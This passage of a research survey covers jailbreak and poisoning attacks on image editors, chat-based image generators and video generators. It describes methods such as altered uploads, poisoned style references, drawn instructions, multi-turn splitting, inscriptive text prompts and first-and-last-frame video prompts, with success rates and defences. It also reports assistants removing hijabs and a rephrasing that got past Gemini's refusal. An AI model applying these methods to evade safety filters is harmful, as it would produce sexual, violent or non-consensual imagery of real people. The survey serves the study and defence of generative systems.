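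Inpainting, the editing mode that MMA-Diffusion attacked, changes only the region the user marks, called the mask. The denoising network receives the surrounding picture at each step so the new part fits in. The prompt may describe only a garment or an object, while the person comes from the picture. Researchers also use inpainting to test whether an erased concept remains in a model. Other editors, such as InstructPix2Pix, need no mask and take the whole picture with a written instruction. Image-to-video generators also take a picture, usually as the first frame.

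An adapter treats the upload as a second prompt. In the widely used IP-Adapter, a public image encoder, often CLIP's, turns the picture into an embedding. Extra layers then feed the embedding into the denoising network alongside the text:

steering signal = text signal + λ × picture signal

The weight λ sets how closely the result follows the picture. A user can supply a forbidden concept through the picture as a vector, which gives a filter no words to check.

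### Altered pictures that override a harmless prompt

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *AdvI2I*, first tested how well text filters stop disguised prompts. A perplexity filter cut SneakyPrompt's success rate from 48% to 28% and MMA-Diffusion's from 100% to 6%. A language model that looked for explicit or nonsensical prompts held every attack tested to 20% or less. The team then put the attack in the input image, which these filters don't check.

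The attacker can read the weights of a public image editor and submits an altered picture with an ordinary prompt. The researchers measured how the text encoder's vectors change when a prompt mentions nudity or violence, then trained a second network to alter pictures so that the editor, given a harmless prompt, produces roughly what that change would have produced. The trained network can alter new pictures without a new search for each one.

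On 200 test pairs of picture and prompt, the altered pictures led to nudity 81.5% of the time on InstructPix2Pix and 82.5% on the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A safety checker cut these rates to 18.0% and 10.5%, but training the network to evade the checker as well raised them to 70.5% and 72.0%. On the inpainting model, 66.5% also got past a related checker that the network had not been trained against, so keeping the checker secret would have helped little here.

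The figures probably overstate the harm. The source pictures came from a collection of suggestive photographs, the detector counted a bare male chest as nudity, and the results include no rate for unaltered pictures. A much cruder version of the attack scored 41.5% on the inpainting model. In the main test, the attack could shift each colour value by up to a quarter of its range, which people would often notice, but halving that limit only lowered success on InstructPix2Pix to 76.5%.

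Pictures prepared on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also worked on several models the attack had not used, including Stable Diffusion 2.0 (80.5%) and an inpainting version of FLUX.1 (74.0%), but the rate on Stable Diffusion 3.0 was only 34.0%. Zeng and colleagues suspect the rate was lower because the developers of Stable Diffusion 3.0 removed explicit pictures from its training data. A difference in design is a less likely explanation, because FLUX.1 has a similar design. If they are right, filtering training data has an advantage over checking requests, because it limits what the model can draw however the request arrives.

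Some apps fix the prompt and let the user supply only a picture. *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model* (Wang, Ge and Wang, 2025) tests whether such apps can be jailbroken, using an attack called PReMA. The attack requires the model's weights. It adjusts the uploaded picture until the generated region resembles a target picture chosen by the attacker, whatever the prompt asks for.

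The team used 50 source pictures and 20 harmless prompts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5's inpainting model, Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 80% of the results as sexual and Q16 flagged 48%. The team reported the average, 64%, which is probably too low because Q16 was not built to detect nudity. The average on Kandinsky 2.2 was 37%. Pictures prepared under one prompt worked about as well under four others, at 57% to 62%.

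The better evidence for PReMA comes from six people who judged its results with Stable Diffusion's safety checker switched on. Only 12% of all the pictures were sexual and got past the checker, but this rose to 74% when the attack also aimed to evade the checker. The altered pictures transferred unevenly between models, and those prepared on Kandinsky 2.2 succeeded only 11% to 17% of the time on the other three.

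A fixed prompt is therefore a weak safeguard for an app that runs a well-known public model. It is less clear what the attacker gains, since anyone with the weights can run the model themselves and type an explicit prompt. Mirage is more useful against a service whose generator the attacker can't download, because it needs only public CLIP models and repeated queries. An altered picture is also more dangerous when someone other than the attacker uploads it.

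### Poisoned reference pictures

*Mind the Trojan Horse* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2025) describes an attack carried out through an innocent user. The attacker posts altered pictures online, such as copies of popular paintings. Someone downloads one as a style reference, uploads it to a service that uses IP-Adapter, and gets a sexual picture. The attacker wants to make the service look biased towards sexual content. The user could also be harmed, because a service that monitors accounts would record the prohibited output under their name.

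The attacker needs only a copy of the image encoder, not access to the generator. The attack alters an ordinary picture so that its embedding is close to that of an explicit one. Each colour value changes by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which most people wouldn't notice.

Chen and colleagues tested five combinations of generator and adapter on ordinary image generation. The table shows the range of rates at which NudeNet found nudity in the generated images.

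| Weight λ | Ordinary reference picture | Poisoned reference picture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.3–1.4% | 2.2–20.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.2–0.6% | 22.4–76.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.1–0.9% | 57.3–83.1% |
| 1.0 | 0–2.0% | 54.1–81.4% |

A user who raises the weight to copy a style more closely therefore tends to strengthen the attack. These results are more convincing than AdvI2I's because the comparison with ordinary pictures shows that almost all the nudity must come from the alteration.

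The attack also worked on a virtual try-on model, which shows a shopper wearing a garment from an uploaded picture. Poisoned garment pictures raised the nudity rate from 0.2% to 56.2%, and the attack had a similar effect on the model's public online demo. In a face-replacement task, the attack could insert the face of a person the attacker chose. On one generator, the score for similarity to that face rose from 0.05 to 0.61. The researchers assumed that the poisoned picture reached the user in a lossless format. Many websites compress the pictures people post, which might weaken the alteration.

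Filters only partly solve the problem, because the user did nothing wrong and expects a normal picture. A service could detect many of the poisoned pictures. For one encoder, their embeddings had an average similarity of 0.30 to the word "nudity", against 0.17 for ordinary pictures. But the service would then refuse a user who had uploaded what looked like a landscape painting. The concept erasure methods the team tested reduced nudity, but the results still didn't resemble the reference picture the user had chosen.

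The team had more success replacing the encoder with one trained to give nearly the same embedding when a picture changes slightly. This reduced nudity about as well as the better erasure methods and brought the results closer to what the user wanted. The replacement handles ordinary pictures a little differently from the original, and Chen and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar kind of alteration might still get past it.

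### Generating first and editing afterwards

An attacker can also split a prohibited request between two tools. *ColJailBreak* (NeurIPS 2024) replaces the prohibited part of a scene with something harmless and has a commercial generator draw the altered scene. An image-editing model then swaps the prohibited element back in. For instance, a weapon can start out as a harmless object of similar shape.

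The commercial service receives an acceptable prompt and returns an acceptable picture. The paper argues that this makes the attack hard to detect, whereas a company can update its filter once it identifies an ordinary jailbreak prompt. If the second step runs on the attacker's own computer with an open-weight model, the commercial service has no check that can stop it, as with the permitted pieces that Glukhov and colleagues described. The service has then supplied only a realistic scene, which helps the attacker less if open models can draw that scene well themselves. If the second step runs on a hosted editor, that editor's safety checker can still catch the finished picture.

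### Instructions drawn on the picture

Newer editing models can follow instructions that the user draws on the picture, such as a circle around an object, an arrow and a few words. *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (Hou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such marks get past safeguards designed mainly for text. Its benchmark, IESBench, contains 1,054 images in 15 risk categories, each with its instruction drawn as marks and an empty text prompt. AI generated 846 of the underlying pictures, and most of the others are real-world images from public sources.

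Hou and colleagues measure attack success as the share of requests that a model does not refuse. This is looser than the usual definition, because a model can accept a request and still return a harmless or botched image. Their "high-risk ratio" counts only edits that carry out the instruction and that an AI judge rates at least 4 out of 5 for harm.

| Model | Not refused | High-risk edit |
|---|---|---|
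| Qwen-Image-Edit, online (Alibaba) | 97.5% | 73.8% |
| Seedream 4.5 (ByteDance) | 94.1% | 83.8% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 52.0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, downloaded | 100% | 90.3% |
| FLUX.2 [dev], downloaded | 100% | 84.6% |
| BAGEL, downloaded | 100% | 70.6% |

The downloaded models ran without any filter, so nothing could block a request. To measure the effect of the marks, the team also wrote a fifth of the requests as text. GPT Image 1.5 accepted 46.8% of these requests as text and 71.7% as marks, and its high-risk edits rose from 42.0% with text to 54.1% with marks. Nano Banana Pro's high-risk edits rose from 44.9% to 71.2%. Results for the other two commercial models barely changed because they seldom refused either version.

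These attacks work only if the model can interpret the marks. Another open model, LongCat-Image, misread so many marks that about 70% of the attacks on it produced harmless images. Better editing models may therefore be more vulnerable, unless their safeguards improve along with their ability to interpret images.

The commercial models also had different weak points. GPT Image 1.5 let through 95.7% of requests to remove or falsify copyright marks, and Nano Banana Pro let through 41.3%. For sexual and non-consensual intimate imagery, the figures were 38.9% and 84.2%, respectively. All four commercial models accepted at least 92% of requests to tamper with evidence. However, some of the benchmark's requests are mild. One that asks for a large pothole in a road counts as both violence and disinformation, though a company's rules may well permit it.

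The judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which the team checked by having people rate 5% of the edited images. Gemini's ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with theirs, and agreement beyond chance was 0.67. Four other AI judges did worse. Gemini rated 75.0% of edits as high-risk and the human raters 75.1%, but Gemini gave higher harm scores on average (4.2 against 3.7), possibly in part because its instructions told it to consider raising the score for harms to groups or society. The high-risk column is therefore reasonably sound overall, but the scores for individual images are less reliable.

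Hou and colleagues propose a defence for editors that already use a vision-language model to read the picture and the prompt. Before editing starts, that model must reason in words about whether the result would be safe, appropriate and legal. This translates visual instructions into language, where safety training is usually stronger. Because the model has already processed the input, the check adds only about 3% to the running time.

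On the downloaded Qwen-Image-Edit, which has no other filter, the defence cut the share of accepted requests from 100% to 66.9% and of high-risk edits from 90.3% to 61.7%. This is a real gain, but most attacks still succeeded. The check stopped nearly all attempts to reconstruct hidden information but did poorly on fabricated or misleading pictures, which the team attributes to the model's limited knowledge of the world. In a smaller test that mixed attacks with harmless marked pictures, the check recognised 75% of attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the third it stopped in the main benchmark.

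### Photographs of real people

When the picture shows a real person, the company also has to decide which edits to forbid. On 1 October 2026 the Guardian published a small test of four AI assistants. According to SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026), the reporter Johana Bhuiyan gave them a picture of a woman in a hijab and asked them to remove the hijab. ChatGPT and Grok complied. Gemini first refused, citing the need for the person's consent, but uncovered her hair when asked to make her look more "western". Claude, which doesn't edit images, responded that it would not make the edit in any case.

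ChatGPT also removed a Sikh man's turban and a nun's habit, but both ChatGPT and Grok refused to remove a woman's dress. ChatGPT explained that removing the dress would expose the body, while removing the hijab only changed a head covering. Later in the conversation, it acknowledged that uncovering the hair of someone who wears a hijab can violate her privacy or religious practice. Grok offered a "less explicit version" of the dress edit instead.

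Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026) describes tests on a picture of an AI-generated woman, which harmed nobody. It reports that in the case behind the tests, a French member of parliament from the far-right National Rally had posted an altered photograph of a real woman without her hijab and long-sleeved dress. The Guardian could not establish what software he had used.

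Gemini apparently had a rule that covered the request, and a change of wording got around it. ChatGPT and Grok, by contrast, seem to have enforced a rule against exposing the body that didn't protect the hijab, so a more accurate classifier would not have helped. This reading relies on what the assistants said about their own decisions, which is weak evidence of company policy, and OpenAI, Google and xAI declined to comment. The Guardian also made too few requests to estimate how often each assistant would comply.

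A rule based on consent would cover both garments. It would also have applied around the start of 2026, when users had Grok sexualise photographs of real women on a large scale. But neither the upload nor the prompt shows whether the person has agreed, and refusing all such edits would block a woman who wants to change a photograph of herself.

Some tools remove hijabs from photographs even when the user has no hostile intent. In Dawn's *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley described uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid image-generation and headshot services. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with AI-generated hair, and the other three gave inconsistent results. A customer who wants a portrait of herself needs a generator that keeps what she is wearing, rather than a stricter filter.

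People might also be able to protect photographs before posting them. Zeng and colleagues used their method in reverse, altering pictures to encode the idea of wearing clothes. This reduced how often explicit requests produced nudity from 96.5% to 24.5%. They tested this only on Stable Diffusion 1.5's inpainting model, and the protection may be weaker on other editors.

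## Image generation inside conversational assistants

When someone edits a photograph in ChatGPT or Gemini, they give their instructions to a chat model. Until 2025, ChatGPT's chat model only wrote prompts for DALL·E 3, which drew the images. On 25 March 2025, OpenAI introduced image generation by GPT-4o, the chat model itself. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the generator as embedded deep in the model's architecture, which lets it use GPT-4o's knowledge of the world, transform users' pictures and reliably put text into images. Google's Gemini began generating images natively the same year.

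### How a chat model draws

A language model produces text one small unit, or token, at a time, and each choice depends on all the tokens before it. A model can draw in the same way if its developer converts pictures into tokens too. The probability of a whole sequence is then

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The sequence contains the user's messages, the model's replies, any uploaded images and finally the new image, which every earlier message can influence.

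OpenAI hinted at such a design when it announced GPT-4o's image generation. The announcement includes a generated photograph of a whiteboard with handwritten notes proposing a single model for text, pixels and sound, which would work on compressed images and leave the final pixels to a separate decoder. The photograph was meant to demonstrate legible handwriting, and OpenAI has not published a full technical description.

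DALL·E 3 received everything in one prompt, so a filter could read all that reached the generator. If the generator is native, a filter that reads only the latest message may miss most of the request. ChatGPT now seems to use a design between these two. OpenAI says the assistant in ChatGPT Images 2.5 still sends requests to an image generation tool, but does not specify whether its check on what the tool receives also covers earlier turns of the conversation.

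OpenAI also analyses uploaded pictures together with the prompt, because a harmless photograph and a harmless instruction can together produce a malicious edit. The company warns that Images 2.5 is realistic enough to make more convincing deepfakes if the safeguards fail.

OpenAI's published failure rates suggest modest progress at best. Flare, the second model in the Images 2.5 release, showed a prohibited image 1.41% of the time, slightly more often than Sunburst. For sexual content, the rate fell from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 1.04% for Flare, and Sunburst's was lower still. For wrongdoing, both newer models had slightly higher rates than Images 2.0, which failed 2.45% of the time. Neither newer model differed significantly from Images 2.0 in any category. OpenAI also groups jailbreak attempts with religious figures and compromising pictures of real people, so the figures don't show how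 the safeguards perform against jailbreaks alone.

### Requests spread over several turns

A user can build a prohibited picture through a series of edits that each look acceptable. Wenxuan Wang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with an attack called Chain-of-Jailbreak, which splits a forbidden request into smaller ones and has the assistant create a picture and then edit it step by step. It got past the safeguards of four OpenAI and Google assistants in more than 60% of cases, compared with 14% for other methods. Those assistants predate native image generation. The researchers also tested a defence in which the model considers what the finished picture would show before drawing it, which stopped more than 95% of the attacks.

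Newer models probably make such attacks easier, because they keep more of a picture intact between edits. OpenAI advertises Images 2.6, from November 2026, partly on its ability to keep characters and details consistent as the user edits. This helps designers, but it also makes a forbidden scene assembled in pieces less likely to lose details added earlier.

Inception, a 2025 attack by Zhao and colleagues, exploits the assistant's memory by spreading the parts of a forbidden request over several messages, which the model then combines. In *TY=>0*, Xie, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own attack on four commercial generators. Inception succeeded on 19% to 34% of requests and needed more than 20 rounds on average. On GPT-Image-2, which refused every unmodified request, it succeeded on 19% of one set of requests and 26% of another. On ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite, it did no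 better overall than sending the requests unmodified.

That test probably understates Inception's effectiveness. Xie and colleagues tried to generate images containing harmful written instructions, but Inception's developers designed it to produce harmful scenes. Xie and colleagues also accessed the models through developer interfaces, which may have given the attack little conversational memory to exploit.

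Spreading a request over several turns mainly defeats checks on the request, but a reliable image safety checker would still block the final picture. A service can also review the whole conversation afterwards, as OpenAI does when it uses reasoning models and human reviewers to look for biological misuse.

### Pictures the user did not describe

A chat model also fills in whatever the user doesn't specify. In early May 2026 the British security company Mindgard examined a prompt that people were sharing because it made ChatGPT draw uncanny pictures. According to Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, the prompt named no subject, yet changing a word or two produced scenes of sexual abuse, torture and death. This is the case mentioned earlier, in which ChatGPT returned pictures of a dead woman.

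A prompt filter has little to flag in a request that names no subject, but the pictures also passed OpenAI's output check. The BBC, which reported the finding in June, noted that ChatGPT had titled one of them "Grim crime scene aftermath". The system had evidently described the picture accurately, so ambiguity is unlikely to explain why the output check failed.

Mindgard emphasises that ChatGPT chose the content "of its own volition". That is somewhat misleading, because Mindgard also acknowledges telling the model in its prompt that it could generate without restriction, which hints at the kind of picture the user wants. It would still be a serious failure if ordinary users could get the same result by slightly altering a popular prompt.

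The table gives the dates of this finding and two related ones. Mindgard's *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) describes an earlier method for making sexualised images of real and fictitious people.

| Finding | Discovered | Reported to the company | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, sexualised images of people | 1 January 2026 | 28 January | 19 February |
| ChatGPT, open-ended prompt | Early May 2026 | May | June, by the BBC |
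| Grok, same open-ended prompt | 11 June 2026 | 12 June | 14 July |

Mindgard received only an automated reply to its May report. After the BBC contacted the company, OpenAI announced that it had added safeguards against this type of prompt, but Mindgard found that small variations still worked. Mindgard suspects that OpenAI added a simple classifier without changing the model's underlying tendency, though an outsider cannot tell which part of the system changed. Analytics Insight's *ChatGPT Investigated After Researchers Claim Simple Prompt Generated Explicit AI Images* reports that OpenAI was also working on a change that would make ChatGPT ask for a missing picture instead of inventing one.

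The jailbreak is less well supported for Grok than for ChatGPT, where OpenAI's decision to add safeguards is good evidence that the problem was real. Axios's *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* describes a video in which the prompt worked, but Grok repeatedly refused it in Axios's own tests. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, did not respond to Axios.

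Mindgard, which sells this kind of testing, does not say how many attempts it made. It found ChatGPT's pictures more realistic and degrading than Grok's, which looked more like horror films or magazine photography. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, suggested to Axios that the companies' training material might explain the difference. This is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can check it.

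### Prohibited text in a harmless-looking picture

Early image generators garbled most writing, as in DALL·E 2's nonsense subtitles. Current ones can fill a poster with readable paragraphs, so they can also produce fraudulent notices or dangerous instructions. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) use the term "inscriptive jailbreak" for getting a generator to produce such text. The scene itself may be harmless, such as a classroom whiteboard, with harmful words written on it. Their definition requires the generator to compose the words itself, so the user's prompt need not contain them.

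The ETCH attack has a language model write the prompt in three parts: a harmless context, a scene in which writing would look natural, and a description of the writing. A vision-language model then inspects the resulting image, decides which part failed and has only that part rewritten, for at most two rounds. On GPT Image 1.5, the full method succeeded with 58% of requests from one test set, compared with 21% for the unmodified requests. The rate fell to 38% when the language model wrote all three parts in a single step. Without the description of the writing, it fell to 16% because the writing tended to come out vague or blurry.

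Xie and colleagues' attack, TYPO, searches over combinations of wording and page design. A language model turns each combination into a prompt, and a safety classifier on the attacker's computer screens the prompt before it goes to the target model. An AI judge scores the resulting image, and the search moves towards the highest-scoring combinations. On GPT-Image-2 this took 2.61 queries per harmful request on average and cost less than four cents.

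Both studies used sets of harmful requests that other researchers had written to test chat models. The table shows each study's range across two of these sets.

| System | Attack | Unmodified request | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1 | ETCH | 19–26% | 42–53% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | ETCH | 21–24% | 44–58% |
| GPT-Image-2 | TYPO | 0% | 95–97% |
| Nano Banana 2 | ETCH | 24–30% | 62% |
| Nano Banana Pro | ETCH | 21–26% | 68–70% |
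| Nano Banana Pro | TYPO | 12–15% | 95–96% |
| Seedream 4.5 | ETCH | 28–34% | 76–77% |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | TYPO | 29–34% | 91–93% |
| Qwen-Image | ETCH | 25–32% | 62–71% |
| Qwen-Image-2 | TYPO | 9–10% | 93–94% |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | ETCH | 27–34% | 82–91% |

The two attacks' success rates are not directly comparable because the teams used different judges and allowed different amounts of searching. ETCH averaged 65.57% across its seven systems, compared with about 35% for the best earlier attack tested. TYPO had a smaller lead over its strongest rival, AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack developed for chat models. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded about 81% of the time on the same four systems, so the weakness doesn't depend on TYPO's method.

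GPT-Image-2 refused every blunt request but failed against TYPO almost every time. In OpenAI's own test of Images 2.0, the ChatGPT release of the same generation, the failure rate for wrongdoing was 2.45%. OpenAI ran fixed prompts through the whole system, while TYPO revises its prompts and doesn't have to get past ChatGPT's chat model.

Xie and colleagues argue that safety training for text does not carry over reliably to text in pictures. They sent 400 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, once asking for a written reply and once asking for a picture. The model complied more often with the picture version in all eight categories, by 43.8 percentage points on average. This probably exaggerates the gap in actual harm, because the team counted only whether the model refused or complied, and it could comply with the picture version by drawing the words of the request without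 answering it.

Ordinary filters did little against either attack. TYPO's prompts passed a keyword filter 95% of the time and a perplexity filter 96%, and the images it produced passed the image classifier Q16 78% of the time. Against ETCH, adding Meta's Llama Guard 2 as a text filter lowered the attack's success rate on Qwen-Image only from 71% to 69%.

A more promising check extracts the writing from the picture and runs a text classifier on it. Only 9% of TYPO's pictures got past such a check when they used a standard page layout, but up to 81% did when the attack arranged the text in unusual ways that people could still read. The check used EasyOCR, a text-recognition program from 2020, which may be the main reason it failed. OpenAI's GPT-5, the judge in the same experiment, read the pictures well enough to score their contents. GPT-5 knew which harmful request to look for, but a service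 that checks its output with a similar model should still catch many pictures that EasyOCR misses.

OpenAI already checks images this way for dangerous biology, and it found the check about as accurate as the ones it uses for text. To test what its image models know about biology and cybersecurity, it had them answer questions by writing their reasoning and final answer inside an image, then graded the final answer. Neither Images 2.5 model reached the level that OpenAI classes as high risk, but OpenAI applies the biological safeguards to them anyway.

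OpenAI also marks its pictures with metadata and an invisible watermark. These can help someone recognise a fake photograph or document, but they don't make harmful written instructions in a picture any less dangerous, because the instructions still work.

### Whether context also improves refusals

A model that can follow a long conversation should also be better at spotting a bad request in one. OpenAI measured part of this effect for GPT-4o with an automated test built from thousands of adversarial conversations that outside testers held with the system. Letting the chat model refuse requests, in addition to the other safeguards, cut the rate of prohibited output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the rate of wrong refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. Wrong refusals are probably much rarer in ordinary use, because the test conversations came from people trying to break the rules.

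Ying and colleagues tried a similar idea against their own attack by having Gemini 3 Flash judge the intent behind each prompt before generation. It caught 64 of 100 ETCH prompts and wrongly blocked only 4 of 200 harmless ones. But the harmless prompts were picture captions and exam questions. Requests for safety posters or textbook pages would have been a harder test because they look much more like the attack.

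These results don't show whether native generators are safer than the older pipelines. White Circle's RISE search gave mixed results for GPT-Image-2 and DALL·E 3, and it didn't include ChatGPT's chat model. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) attributes part of the general uncertainty about safety to evaluations that each cover a single modality or threat. A cleaner experiment would give one assistant the same requests under identical filters, having it generate images natively in one condition and write prompts for a separate generator in the other.

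## Video generators: frames, motion and scene changes

Video generators share the weaknesses of image generators and add new ones, because a clip can depict something that no single frame shows. *TempQ-Jail* (Fang, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of a pickpocket. One shot shows someone approaching a pedestrian, another a hand touching clothing, and a third the person walking away. Each shot looks innocent alone, but together they depict a theft. A checker that judges frames one at a time would pass the clip even if it examined every frame.

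A video generator also has to invent whatever the prompt leaves out. In *TrajShield*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) call the resulting danger "temporally emergent risk". Their example is a prompt for two men arguing heatedly in a parking lot. The prompt mentions no violence, but a generator that continues the scene plausibly may show the men hitting each other before the clip ends. An image generator draws a single moment, so the scene has much less room to escalate.

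### What a sampled check misses

According to *Between Safe Boundaries* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a typical video filter runs an image classifier on a sample of frames and blocks the clip if any of them looks harmful. Sampling saves computation but leaves the frames in between unchecked.

A 5-second clip at 24 frames a second has 120 frames. If the filter checks eight evenly spaced frames, it skips 14 after each one, so a harmful event lasting 10 frames, or about 0.4 seconds, can fit inside a gap. If the event is equally likely to start at any point, the filter misses it about 36% of the time. At one frame per second, it misses the event about 63% of the time. To always catch it, the filter would have to check every tenth frame, or 12 in all. Checking more frames takes more compute and, like checking an image region by region, causes more false alarms.

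### T2VSafetyBench

Much of the research on these problems uses T2VSafetyBench, a set of prohibited prompts that Yibo Miao and colleagues published in 2024. It contains 5,151 prompts, according to *T2V-OptJail* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025). Some come from collections of real users' prompts, GPT-4 wrote others, and jailbreak methods adapted from attacks on image generators produced the rest.

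Eleven of the 14 categories would also suit an image benchmark: explicit sexual content, borderline sexual content, violence, gore, disturbing scenes, real public figures, discrimination, politically sensitive subjects, copyrighted material, crime and misinformation. The other three (sequential action, dynamic variation and coherent context) concern how a scene develops.

Liu and colleagues ran 700 of the prompts, 50 from each category, on four generators. GPT-4 judged that 55.7% of the prompts produced unsafe video on Open-Sora, an open-weight model to which the team had added filters. The rates on three commercial services were 47.7% for Pika, 32.9% for Luma and 29.3% for Kling. Human ratings were within about five percentage points of GPT-4's.

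Later researchers filtered the benchmark before using it. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Two Frames Matter*, explain that the release mixes plain prompts with prompts that an attack has already altered. Testing a new attack on an altered prompt would not show how much the new attack contributes, so they kept only unique prompts in natural language and drew 50 per category. Zou and colleagues chose plain prompts for the same reason.

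Even so, studies that use the benchmark disagree widely. On Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, Zou and colleagues found that 90.71% of plain prompts produced unsafe video, whereas Peng and colleagues reported 32.7% for the benchmark's prompts. On Google's Veo 3.1, the figures were 70.29% and 39.2%. The two teams drew different samples and used different AI judges, and the services may have changed between the tests. The difference in judges alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because three human raters put Zou and colleagues' Sora 2 figure at 91.56%. Success rates on video generators are therefore comparable only within one study.

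### Searching when every attempt costs a video

T2V-OptJail, Liu and colleagues' attack, has a language model rewrite a prohibited prompt over many rounds. In each round, the attack scores the new version and several slight variations of it on whether the filter blocked them, what share of the video's frames resembled the original request, and whether the prompt and a caption of the finished video kept the request's meaning. Scoring the variations together favours prompts that still work when a word changes.

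GPT-4 judged the attack successful on 67.1% of requests on Open-Sora, 55.9% on Pika, 43.0% on Luma and 37.9% on Kling. These rates are 8 to 11 percentage points higher than those of the benchmark's own prompts, so most of the successes needed no search. Success also varied widely by topic. Requests about public figures succeeded 96% of the time on Pika and 32% on Luma, while copyright requests succeeded 22% of the time on Pika and 90% on Luma.

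The search has to generate a video to score each candidate, which is slow and expensive. To reduce the number of attempts, Fang and colleagues built TempQ-Jail, a program that writes 40 disguised versions of a request using several existing methods. Small networks trained on 450 past attempts then predict which versions will pass the filter, produce the harmful content and keep it on screen. The program submits the most promising versions first.

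TempQ-Jail and six earlier attacks were tested on CogVideoX-5B, an open-weight model, behind a GPT-4o mini prompt filter. A strict success required the video to show the harm, match the original request and sustain the harm over time. Within ten attempts, TempQ-Jail succeeded on 65.4% of requests, and the best earlier attack on 61.4%. With a single attempt, T2V-OptJail did slightly better than TempQ-Jail, so the ranking adds only a little.

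For four of the earlier attacks, 73% to 89% of all attempts got past the prompt filter but produced a safe video. As in the tests of image generators, disguising the prompt had often removed what the generator needed to make the prohibited content.

### A harmless beginning and end

Some attacks leave the harmful part out of the prompt altogether. A prompt might describe an intact vase on a shelf and then shards on the floor. It never mentions a fall, but almost every plausible sequence between those two moments contains one. If x₁ and x_T are the described first and last frames and Z is a possible sequence between them, then

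P(harm | x₁, x_T) ≈ Σ P(Z | x₁, x_T), summed over every harmful Z

The attacker looks for two harmless descriptions that make this sum large. The generator then fills in the frames between them, because it denoises the whole clip together and has to connect the two ends smoothly.

In *Two Frames Matter*, a language model reduces a prohibited request to descriptions of its first and last frames, then replaces explicit words with vaguer ones. GPT-4o checked one frame from every half second of the resulting video and counted the video as unsafe if any of those frames was unsafe.

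*Between Safe Boundaries* also describes the moments before and after the harmful event, but searches more extensively for a good pair of descriptions. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which treats each rewording as a branch and focuses on the branches that score well while still trying some of the others. Most of the scoring uses only text. The program generates videos only for the few best candidates and uses the results to redirect the search, so it needed an average of 2.46 videos per request on Veo 3.1.

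The table compares these two attacks with the benchmark's prompts and the strongest earlier attack in each study.

| Study and service | Benchmark prompt | Best earlier attack | Beginning-and-end attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: Pixverse V5 | 28% | 45% | 52% |
| Hailuo 02 (MiniMax) | 33% | 48% | 60% |
| Kling 2.1 (Kuaishou) | 35% | 46% | 49% |
| Seedance 1.0 Pro (ByteDance) | 34% | 44% | 45% |
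| Peng and colleagues: Veo 3.1 (Google) | 39.2% | 56.0% | 69.6% |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | 32.7% | 52.3% | 60.4% |
| Seedance | 36.1% | 51.4% | 61.3% |
| Kling v1 | 35.3% | 56.0% | 64.6% |

The best evidence that the gap itself matters is that attacks succeed less often when the prompt fills it. When Chen and colleagues also described a middle frame, the average success rate across their four services fell from about 52% to 31.5%. In a similar test on Veo 3.1, Peng and colleagues found that searching over the original prompt instead of a pair of moments lowered success from 69.6% to 45.2%.

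The gap doesn't explain every success, though. For pornography, Chen and colleagues' attack worked about 91% of the time, but only 33% without the step that replaces explicit words. For sequential actions, removing the step that leaves out the middle cut success from 63% to 21%. Vague wording seems to matter most when a single frame can show the harm, and the gap seems to matter more when the harm is an event.

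Both attacks did poorly on requests for public figures and copyrighted material. Peng and colleagues suggest that these requests are harder because the generator also has to draw a recognisable face or logo after the prompt gets through. On Sora 2, their attack succeeded on 16% of requests for public figures and 14% for copyrighted material.

Fang and colleagues found much lower success rates when they retested the attacks. Within ten attempts, *Two Frames Matter* achieved strict success on 20.0% of requests and *Between Safe Boundaries* on 38.6%. The prompts from *Two Frames Matter* always got past the filter, but 84% of its attempts produced a safe video. The test clips had only 17 frames, or about two seconds, which leaves little time for an event to develop. CogVideoX-5B may also be worse than the commercial services at inferring what should happen between two moments. If so, these attacks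 will become more effective as generators improve.

### Harmless scenes, sounds and styles

The "best earlier attack" in Peng and colleagues' half of the table is SceneSplit, which Wonjun Lee and colleagues published in 2025. It divides a prohibited story into scenes that each look harmless and relies on their order to convey the rest. After a failure, it rewrites the scene that most influenced the result. It also saves successful ways to split a story and reuses them.

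Peng and colleagues' beginning-and-end attack beat SceneSplit on average. On Sora 2, however, SceneSplit succeeded on 68% of requests for sequential actions, compared with 54% for the beginning-and-end attack. An attacker who wants several events in a particular order may need to describe some of them.

In Chen and colleagues' half of the table, the strongest earlier attack is VEIL, from Zonghao Ying and colleagues (2025). It combines an ordinary scene with a described sound and a visual style. The sound can imply an event that the text doesn't name, because generators learn from their training data which sights and sounds belong together. A filter that looks for prohibited actions may therefore find none. VEIL was almost as effective as *Two Frames Matter*, trailing by one point on Seedance and three on Kling.

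### Starting from a picture

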